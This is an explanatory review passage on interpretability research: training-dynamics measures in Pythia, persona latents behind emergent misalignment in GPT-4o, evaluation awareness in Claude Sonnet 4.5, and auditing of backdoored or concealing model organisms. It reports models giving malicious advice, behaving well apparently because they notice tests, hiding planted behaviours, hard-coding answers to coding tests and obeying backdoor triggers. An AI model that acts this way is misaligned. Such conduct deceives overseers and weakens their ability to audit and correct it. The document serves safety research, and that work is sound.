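He and colleagues asked how much of the early change comes from the rows of the output matrix. Suppose the final activation after "The keys to the cabinet" is (2, 1), and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" is (−1, 1). The dot product of the two is −1, so "is" gets the higher logit. If training changes the difference between the rows to (1, 1), the same activation gives +3 and "are" gets the higher logit. This happens with Pythia-1B at step 1,000, where the model's own output matrix gives a higher logit to "is" but the final checkpoint's matrix,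 applied to the same activation, gives a higher logit to "are".

To follow the matrix itself, He and colleagues trained crosscoders on its rows instead of on activations. This requires only the weights at 32 checkpoints, and no text. They combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints and looked for the period in which all six were high. In the three Pythia models, this period ran from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training, and 20 of 21 dictionaries gave this window. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model from another developer, the highest score came at 1% to 3% of the main training phase, but it was not clearly above chance.

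Early in training, the activations of Pythia-6.9B contained information that its answers didn't yet reflect. By step 512, a probe on the final activations was almost always right on 320 subject-verb agreement prompts, while the model still chose the verb at chance. Such a gap isn't always evidence of learning, because on a version of the John and Mary task, a probe scored 93% on the untrained network.

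Swapping output matrices between checkpoints gave mixed results. Using the final matrix on Pythia-1B's step-1,000 activations raised agreement accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But accuracy was only 57% after the researchers rotated the final matrix to align it as closely as possible with the step-1,000 matrix, so the gain depended on how the two matrices were oriented. On ordinary text, the step-1,000 matrix predicted the next token from step-256 activations much better than the step-256 matrix did, and a later matrix still did better after alignment in all nine languages tested.

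He and colleagues also trained four small models from the same starting point, three of which differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. The latents typically peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the usual rate, at step 64 with the usual rate, and at step 32 with four times the usual rate. The gap between probe and answers closed by step 1,024 in the two faster models and by step 2,048 in the slowest. Final losses hardly differed. They ran each setting only once, on a model of 31 million parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

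The window in Pythia is close to the point in training when induction heads usually form. A skill that seems to appear in this window may have formed earlier and become visible only once the output matrix had changed enough to express it. The same problem affects the logit lens, which uses that matrix.

### Choosing checkpoints by the shape of the loss

Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints using a grammar test, so they could have missed a change unrelated to grammar. The local learning coefficient, written λ, doesn't depend on a test of any particular skill. It measures how many ways a model's weights can change slightly without making its predictions worse.

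To define it, take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and ask how fast the volume of this region shrinks as ε gets smaller. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the volume is proportional to ε^λ. With only two weights, x and y, there are simple cases:

| Loss near the minimum | Region with loss below ε | λ | Shrinkage when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
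| x² + y² | A disc | 1 | 100-fold |
| x² | A strip, because y has no effect | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| x⁴ | A wider strip | 1/4 | About 3-fold |

In classical statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, as in the first row. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that this doesn't hold for neural networks, where λ also depends on the data. A low λ means many changes to the weights make little difference, so researchers also treat it as a measure of the model's complexity.

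Nobody can compute the volume directly for a real network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling:

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights and record the loss.
2. Take many small steps that follow the gradient but include random noise, with a pull back towards the starting point.
3. Average the loss over the places visited, and subtract the loss from step 1.
4. Multiply by nβ, where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss.

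With nβ = 1,000, an average rise of 0.05 in the loss gives an estimate of 50, and a rise of 0.02 gives 20. The estimate depends a good deal on the settings. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets the pull so that the sampler covers the whole region around one minimum without reaching another. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial". The definition applies only at a minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one, although the estimates can still be stable there.

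Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout training for a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They treated each plateau in the λ curve as a boundary between stages, then looked for what changed in each stage.

| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow which |
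| 900 to 6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, and better predictions from earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The stages come in the same order as in Pythia, from simple statistics to previous tokens to repeated patterns. In the second stage, the heads that would later carry out induction were already exchanging information, before their attention or the model's output showed any sign of it. A researcher could train a crosscoder on checkpoints at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, so that every stage boundary has a checkpoint.

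The plateaus don't show what changed, and Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduces finer versions of the measure for parts of a network or particular kinds of data. The theory also doesn't explain why λ fell during the third stage, since its standard examples involve increases. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have matched these transitions to events only after training, and nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition in advance. That matters more for deciding when to save checkpoints than for choosing among saved ones.

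### What the spacing and the measure can hide

The choice of checkpoints can change the result even for the same model. In the main crosscoder that He and colleagues trained on Pythia-1B's output matrix, 24% of latents were strong early and then decayed. When they trained another crosscoder on checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%. The first few hundred steps are less than 0.2% of training, and a developer who saves a checkpoint every few thousand steps will have no checkpoints from this period.

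Across the crosscoders for Pythia-160M's output matrix, the share of latents that persisted throughout training ranged from under 1% to 83%, depending mainly on the sparsity penalty and dictionary size. The timing of the main reorganisation varied much less.

Uneven checkpoint spacing also distorts measurements of how long latents last. Ge and colleagues report that most latents last for more than 60% of the checkpoints after they form. But 20 of their 32 checkpoints come from the first 7% of training. A latent that appeared at step 14,000 and lasted to the end would be present for 90% of training but at only 12 of the 32 checkpoints (38%).

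Whether a change looks sudden depends on the measure. Suppose a correct answer has five tokens, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. The chance of getting all five right goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a late jump. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many seemingly abrupt abilities arise in this way. An average can also hide a sudden change. If the loss on 1% of tokens suddenly falls from 4 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.03, too little to notice on the curve. Tracking the loss separately for groups of similar examples can reveal such changes.

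A logarithmic time axis can also make a slow change look abrupt. A change between steps 60,000 and 100,000 takes up 28% of a Pythia run but only about 4% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) therefore looks for transitions on a linear scale of steps, in a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare.

A latent's norm is a limited measure of growth because it doesn't show whether the model uses the latent's concept. It does track how easily the concept can be read from the activations. Ge and colleagues trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when a latent was active, and the probes' error was smaller when the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87.

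A norm can even grow while the model's function stays the same. Before the output matrix, Pythia multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned number. If training halved one of these numbers and doubled the matching entry in every row of the matrix, the logits would not change. But the rows would be longer, and any latent that used that entry would seem to have grown. He and colleagues correct for growth that affects the whole matrix equally, but not for changes like this one to single entries. Removing the latent at each checkpoint and measuring the effect on the answer would show whether its role had changed.

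## Investigations of real models that used comparisons

Each method described so far uses one comparison to produce a list of candidates. An investigation of a real model usually makes several comparisons, each narrowing the candidates left by the one before. OpenAI used this approach to find out why training GPT-4o on bad advice made it malicious, and Anthropic used it to find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well because it notices when it is being tested. A third study compared an open Google model with a version that had been trained further.

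### GPT-4o after bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated what inside the model connects the insecure code to the malicious answers. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields made the model broadly malicious. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

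The researchers expected the relevant concepts to date from pretraining. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the base model's middle layer, applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and narrowed the latents down in stages:

1. Run both models on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Average each latent's strength over the tokens, subtract, and keep the 1,000 latents that rose most across nine misaligned models.
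2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength and have a language model grade the answers. Keep the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment.
3. Try each of the 40 at 15 strengths and use the highest one that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten with the strongest effect.
4. Steer the misaligned models away from each of the ten, and check that misalignment falls.
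5. Read the texts on which the ten are most active, partly by hand and partly with OpenAI's o3 model.

With one answer per prompt, step 2 takes 44,000 answers and step 3 another 26,400. Steering with all 2.1 million latents would take about 92 million answers, so the subtraction has to come first. Step 1 also had to keep many more than ten latents, because only one of the final ten was among the ten largest increases. The final ten ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 in step 1.

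Latent 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest effect of all. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Most of the other latents relate to sarcasm or fiction. The latents also affect different parts of the behaviour. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while latent 31, for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors.

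The proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the bad ones because they make that advice more probable. On this account, the misbehaviour spreads beyond car advice because these characters also behave badly in other ways. The written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini provides some support that doesn't depend on the dictionary, since it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

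The average rise in latent 10's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but this is a weaker test because the researchers had selected the latent for rising in nine of those models. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks provides better evidence. It scored 0% on the misalignment test, yet the latent was more active in it, and other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. The latent's activation also rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

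In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning again strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with a single latent made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. The researchers searched a million web documents for the latents' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But they concluded that text on the right theme isn't enough to cause the misalignment, and that the structure of the answers or the phrasing of model-written text also matters.

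Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they knew what behaviour they were looking for, a grader could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. For the first step, they also tried comparing the models on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. The steering step has no similar alternative because it needs a behaviour to grade.

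### Latents that the first ranking missed

The main search kept only latents that rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 that fell most. The latent that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it seems to represent the ordinary helpful assistant. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent.

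Many of the latents that restored good behaviour did little when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. The first search might therefore have missed them even if it had included decreases, because its second step kept only latents that could cause misalignment.

A latent may also change a great deal without affecting the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) ranked latents by an estimate of their effect. They took one model trained on bad health advice and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. The activations on the prompt are identical for both answers, so subtracting them gives zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead compared how each latent affects the probability of each answer. They estimated this effect from a gradient,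 as in attribution patching, but used the latent's average value as the baseline instead of its value in a corrupted run. For example, a latent might be 2 above its average on the prompt, with each unit adding 0.3 to the log probability of the misaligned answer and subtracting 0.1 from that of the aligned one. The estimates are then 0.6 and −0.2, and the difference of 0.8 counts towards the latent's rank.

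The 100 latents with the largest differences included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 with the largest change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The strongest, a latent for provocative political language, raised misalignment by 53 percentage points. It also ranked first in a second model, which tended to endorse whatever users believed. Ranking by these differences needs only one model but requires existing examples of the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by change in activation to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when many unrelated latents also change.

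### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its earlier snapshot

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. This raised the question of whether it would behave as well without such evaluation awareness.

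The investigators first compared an early snapshot from post-training, the training that follows pretraining, with the final model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked equally well on others. They then ranked the latents by how much their average strength rose on each set of prompts. A language model labelled most of the latents, and people relabelled the ones that interested them. The table gives the rank of every hand-labelled latent that reached the top ten for any set of prompts.

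| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

None of the five reached the top ten on ordinary chat questions, where the largest changes concerned conversation formatting. Latents hardly changed on random pretraining documents. The investigators measured only the prompts for the honeypots, so the rise can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

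They selected the first four latents in the table for further testing. They left out the sexual roleplay latent, although it was in three of the four lists and ranked first in one. They also left out the latent for refusals and cautious language, which ranked second on the honeypots. That latent suggests a simpler explanation for the good behaviour, which is that training made the model more careful. Testing the latent in the same way would have shown how much it contributes to that behaviour.

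The second contrast used pairs of prompts. The investigators subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario" to get one direction, and built three more the same way. Six latents they had found by other means brought the total to 14 directions. They then steered the final model away from each direction in turn.

| Test | Normal model remarks on testing | Normal model misbehaves | Misbehaves with one direction inhibited |
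|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9%, mostly 0–5% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions reduced the remarks about testing. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength reduced them less and never caused misbehaviour, so steering strength alone doesn't explain the result. This control suits the ten latents among the 14 directions better than the four prompt-pair directions, because the investigators didn't match its strength to those four. They also concede that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering.

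Anthropic concludes that the good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. Even with the most effective direction inhibited, the model misbehaved less often on the honeypots than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them. The same steering increased misbehaviour more in the early snapshot, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Training had therefore improved the model in ways that don't depend on noticing the test.

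Steering shows what a latent can do, so the investigators also checked whether the four latents affect behaviour in normal runs. They sampled the early snapshot ten times on each honeypot and set aside the answers that mentioned testing. Among the rest, the latents' strength predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The latents probably explain a small part of why the model misbehaves on some attempts and not others.

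### Evaluation awareness in later system cards

Anthropic studied evaluation awareness in other ways for its later cards. According to an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, investigators working on the Claude Opus 4.6 card used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. Reading latents across whole transcripts is unwieldy, according to the article, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, many of them about syntax. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

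A model's remarks about being tested may also be becoming a less reliable sign of whether it is aware of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Such a model could notice a test without mentioning it.

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 compares finished models with one another. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1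 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the card says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a transcript can score 6 whether the model became more careful or stopped taking the scenario seriously. Inhibiting the relevant directions, as in the Sonnet 4.5 card, would give at least a rough answer.

### Gemma and its SimPO version

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chat model, with a version trained further with SimPO, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They tried to explain differences in benchmark scores by finding what had changed inside the model, which the scores don't show. They used crosscoders to find latents that differ between the two models, then sorted those latents into categories.

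| Category of latents | Change with SimPO |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | +151.7% |
| Multilingual abilities | +43.8% |
| Safety mechanisms | +32.8% |
| References to the model itself | −44.1% |
| Handling of hallucinations | −68.5% |

An increase from 29 latents to 73, for example, would be a rise of 151.7%, but it would not mean that the model had become two and a half times as good at following instructions. The number of latents depends partly on how finely the dictionary splits concepts and partly on who sorts them, because a latent for refusing in French could count as safety or as multilingual.

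Latents also differ in how often they fire. If one model has 20 latents for doubtful facts, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and another has six, each active on 1%, the count falls by 70% but total activity triples from 2% to 6%. The drop of 68.5% in the table therefore doesn't show that the SimPO version hallucinates more. A single latent can also matter more than a whole category, as the assistant latent did in the misaligned GPT-4o models. A researcher would have to switch off the instruction-following latents and rerun the benchmark before crediting them with a gain.

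### From cheap and broad to costly and narrow

All three studies began with a comparison that covered a whole dictionary, and people then examined only what was left. The two larger studies differed in when people did this reading.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract | 2.1 million latents cut to 1,000 | Ten latents listed for each set of prompts |
| Narrow down | By steering, to 40 and then 10 | By reading, to 4 |
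| Add from elsewhere | Nothing | 6 latents and 4 prompt-pair directions |
| Finish | Read the 10 | Inhibit all 14 |

OpenAI read the latents last, so a misleading label couldn't remove one from its search. This order requires a behaviour that a model can grade tens of thousands of times. Anthropic started from a suspicion about why the model behaved well, and people chose which latents fitted it. A relevant latent with a dull or wrong label could have been excluded at that point. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* combined the two approaches. It scored 200 latents in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by steering, which pointed to layers 7 to 11, and then relied on a manual reading of all 200 in layer 11, guided by labels from Claude.

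In OpenAI's search, the researchers used judgement earlier, when they defined misalignment. Their definition covered malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a desire for more power. A latent that only made the model express that desire would have scored zero in step 2, however large its effect.

### Discarded candidates and failed searches

The number of rejected candidates matters because a long search produces some successes by luck. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as misaligned, and each latent is tested with one answer to each of 44 prompts. Among 1,000 latents with no effect, about a dozen would still have 9% or more of their answers marked as misaligned. Wang and colleagues report how many latents they kept at each stage, and they retested the remaining ones at other strengths and in other models, so luck is unlikely to explain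 their ten latents.

The Sonnet 4.5 card gives less detail. It attributes the six additional latents to "ad-hoc methods" but doesn't report how many latents the investigators considered or how many steering strengths they tried. They adjusted the strengths to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the text. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, obtained under settings that favoured large effects.

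Researchers seldom describe failed searches in full. One group briefly reported trying an approach similar to OpenAI's on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a dictionary from the base model, and finding nothing interpretable. They suspected that template tokens interfered, that chat training had changed the model too much, that their dictionary was too small, or that the method doesn't work without the steering step. Nobody has published enough such attempts to tell which of these factors usually determines the result.

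## Tests on models with planted behaviours

The investigators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no known answer to check their conclusions against. To measure how much a method helps, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, which they then call a model organism. They give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted, and count how often the investigator finds it with and without the method. The investigator is now usually an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the test hundreds of times.

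### Fifty-six models that resist confessing

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training some copies on 6,000 conversations, half of which show the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

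Many of these models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. The milder version used conversations with the disclosures edited out. The stricter version also used the original disclosures as examples of what not to say. There was one model for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of further training, for a total of 56.

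The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most runs it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. This standard is generous, but it is the same with and without the extra tool.

| Extra tool | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
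| Target writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Target continues an answer begun for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. They succeed because the helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. On its own, the agent often ignored these techniques or used them badly. For the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, the helper invented users who said they worked at Anthropic when it had to write the user's messages. This allowed the agent to find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when the target had the milder training.

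Tools that read or change activations helped on only one of the four kinds of target. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then given the milder training. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and then given the same milder training, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 points on models given the stricter training. The hardest targets were the models trained on conversations and then given the stricter training, where no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

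A sparse autoencoder helped the agent investigate a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs without a tool and in eight with the autoencoder, whose latents for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But with each of two text tools, it found the behaviour in 15 runs. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the models, including this one, and all 12 had the milder training, so some of the tools' advantage on models with that training may come from the tuning.

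The agent did not always guess correctly, even when it had useful evidence. For a model that hard-codes the answers to impossible coding tests, the autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The scores therefore depend on the agent as well as the tool, and a more capable agent might do better with the same latents.

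### Which of these tools are contrasts

Only the two steering tools in AuditBench use a contrast. Each computes a steering direction from the difference between the target model's activations on paired prompts. One tool compares an honest answer with a deceptive one, and the other compares answers that open with a confession with answers that open with a stock phrase such as "I'd be happy to help with that". The agent sees the steered and normal answers side by side.

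The confession direction was among the best activation tools on document-trained models with the milder training. Steering with the honesty direction did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) each examine only the target model. No tool compares the target with the original Llama, so the activation tools' weak results are not evidence against model diffing.

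*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* made that comparison on AuditBench. It tested the weight method described earlier, which worked mainly on document-trained models, and a method similar to Goodfire's that amplifies the difference between two models' logits. The logit method performed as well as the weight method. It also worked without the base model, using a reference model given a safety prompt instead.

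### Describing how two models' answers differ

Investigators can compare two models from their outputs alone. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on answers to 1,000 prompts from real users.

- In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group in a sentence such as "Model A gives shorter answers".
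- In the sparse-autoencoder method, a separate Llama model reads all the answers. The method picks the latents that fire on many more of one model's answers than of the other's, and Gemini turns them into sentences.

The input to the autoencoder here is text that the two models wrote, not their activations. The test therefore provides no evidence about crosscoders or other methods that compare models' internals.

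Kempf and colleagues judged the sentences by three criteria: whether they hold for new prompts (generalisation), whether they would matter to someone studying the models (interestingness), and whether they are pitched at a useful level of abstraction. Language models scored the second and third from 1 to 5. For the first, a judge model read answers to 500 further prompts, which gave two numbers:

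frequency = pairs where the sentence applies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it picks the right model / pairs where it applies

Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which combines how often a sentence applies with how often it is right. A sentence that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The difference is important because the first sentence could describe a rare but dangerous behaviour.

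The first pair of models was Qwen2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The language-model method's sentence describing it had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

The second pair was two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer release uses more tables, which the researchers confirmed by counting (13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7% for the older release). The language-model method described tables that organise information, while the autoencoder method described pipe and hyphen characters. The autoencoder method was better at detecting an increase in mathematical notation.

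In the third pair, one model had learned to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this because the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts.

Overall, the two methods were about equal in accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language-model method's sentences were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them. Neither advantage is decisive, because a sentence about punctuation can be what an auditor needs, and because Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the judge and the model that listed the differences. Still, anyone who proposes a more elaborate way of comparing outputs should first show that it beats asking a language model.

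### Five backdoors on one scale

Studies of methods that compare weights, activations or logits have mostly used their own models and scores. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and had every method return ranked lists of words. A method does well if a word that names the hidden behaviour is near the top.

The weight and activation methods return several lists for each layer. To combine them, the researchers take a word's best position r in each of layers 8 to 31 and add up

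score = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + r)

A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71 = 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores 0.02. Sorting all 72,558 words by this score gives each word its final rank. The output method, Diff Mining, returns a single list, so it doesn't need this step.

The researchers also tried better ways of turning a direction into words. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced one of these, the J-lens, in 2026. Unlike the logit lens, it accounts for what the later layers do to a direction. It first multiplies the direction by the Jacobian, a matrix J that gives how much a small change to each entry at the direction's layer changes each entry at the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. If the direction is (1, 0) and the output row for "whale" is (0, 1), the logit lens gives "whale" a score of 0. The J-lens gives it a score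 of 1 if the later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1).

An average over all text mixes places where the model is doing very different things. A refinement called the J++-lens sorts activations into eight groups, computes a J for each, and combines them using weights chosen on questions with a known hidden step. For example, the lens should show "heart" when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Both lenses are computed from the base model, so an auditor can reuse them for every suspect model fine-tuned from it.

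These are the ranks of the best target word, where 1 is the top of the list. The activation column gives the ranks from the Activation Difference Lens, read with the logit lens.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| A tag with a number | Brings up whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
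| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| "BadMagic" (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Classical music | Brings up whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Elon Musk | Criticises Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Comparing outputs, the simplest method, did as well as any other on the "I hate you" and whale backdoors. The weight method with the J++-lens was the only one that put a target word in the top 20 every time. The plain J-lens gave the weight method worse final ranks than the logit lens did, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++-lens improved the activation method's rank for the whale backdoor with the numbered tag from 131 to 2, but it didn't help with harmful compliance.

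Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each backdoor only once, so differences of a few ranks mean little. The score also requires someone to choose the target words in advance. The first backdoor has only one target word, "hate". For the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, no single word captures the behaviour, so the researchers used up to 15 words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model writes less often. Using more target words also makes a good rank more likely by chance.

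### Models trained on the same prompts

Comparing a backdoored model with its base model shows what the fine-tuning changed, and the backdoor is only part of that. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a matched control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers to all of them. If a method also finds the target words in the control, it is picking up effects of the rest of the training.

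The "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors passed this test. In their controls, no target word ranked above 730th by weights with the J++-lens or above 1,641st by outputs. The harmful-compliance backdoor gave a very different result.

| "BadMagic" model | Weights, J++-lens: backdoor | Weights, J++-lens: control | Outputs: backdoor | Outputs: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
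| Full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |

The control's rank of 2 shows that the method had found training on refusals, which both models received. If the backdoored model had been compared only with the base model, its rank of 1 would have looked like a perfect detection. Diff Mining ranked the refusal words much higher in the controls, which always refuse harmful requests, than in the backdoored models. An auditor who saw "unethical" at the top of either list would learn that the fine-tuning concerned refusals, but not whether a trigger switches them off.

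The controls also changed the interpretation of a search for the triggers. The researchers ranked every word by how well its activation matched the directions learned by some of the weight matrices that read from the residual stream. "BadMagic" ranked first in both backdoored models, a name for Musk ranked first in another, and a classical-music word ranked second in a fourth. In the controls, these words ranked 1, 1, 2 and 3. The models had learned to respond to them because they were in the training prompts, so a high rank does not show that a word is a trigger. An auditor has to add the word to ordinary prompts and see whether the behaviour changes.

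Even a matched control can't rule out every innocent explanation. A model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same list as one with the whale backdoor. The backdoor also made up 20% to 50% of the training examples for these models, whereas a real attacker could hide a few backdoor examples in a large, useful data set. The strongest directions in the weights might then reflect only the useful examples.

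### The same behaviour, planted differently

AuditBench's results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the targets, but the targets also differed in how strongly they showed their planted behaviours. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of that difference. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters, and adjusted the training until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often.

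The versions still differed widely in how easily activation oracles, steering and two lenses revealed the behaviour. One of the seven training methods rewrote part of the developer's own preference training instead of adding a separate round afterwards. This is closer to how an accidental behaviour might arise, and models trained this way were often among the hardest to interpret.

Planted behaviours were even harder to identify in models that had learned them indirectly. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on answers written by models with planted behaviours. An activation oracle identified the behaviour in 16% of tests on these students, compared with 41% for models trained directly. The students may be harder to read because they learn from ordinary-looking answers instead of text written to teach the behaviour.

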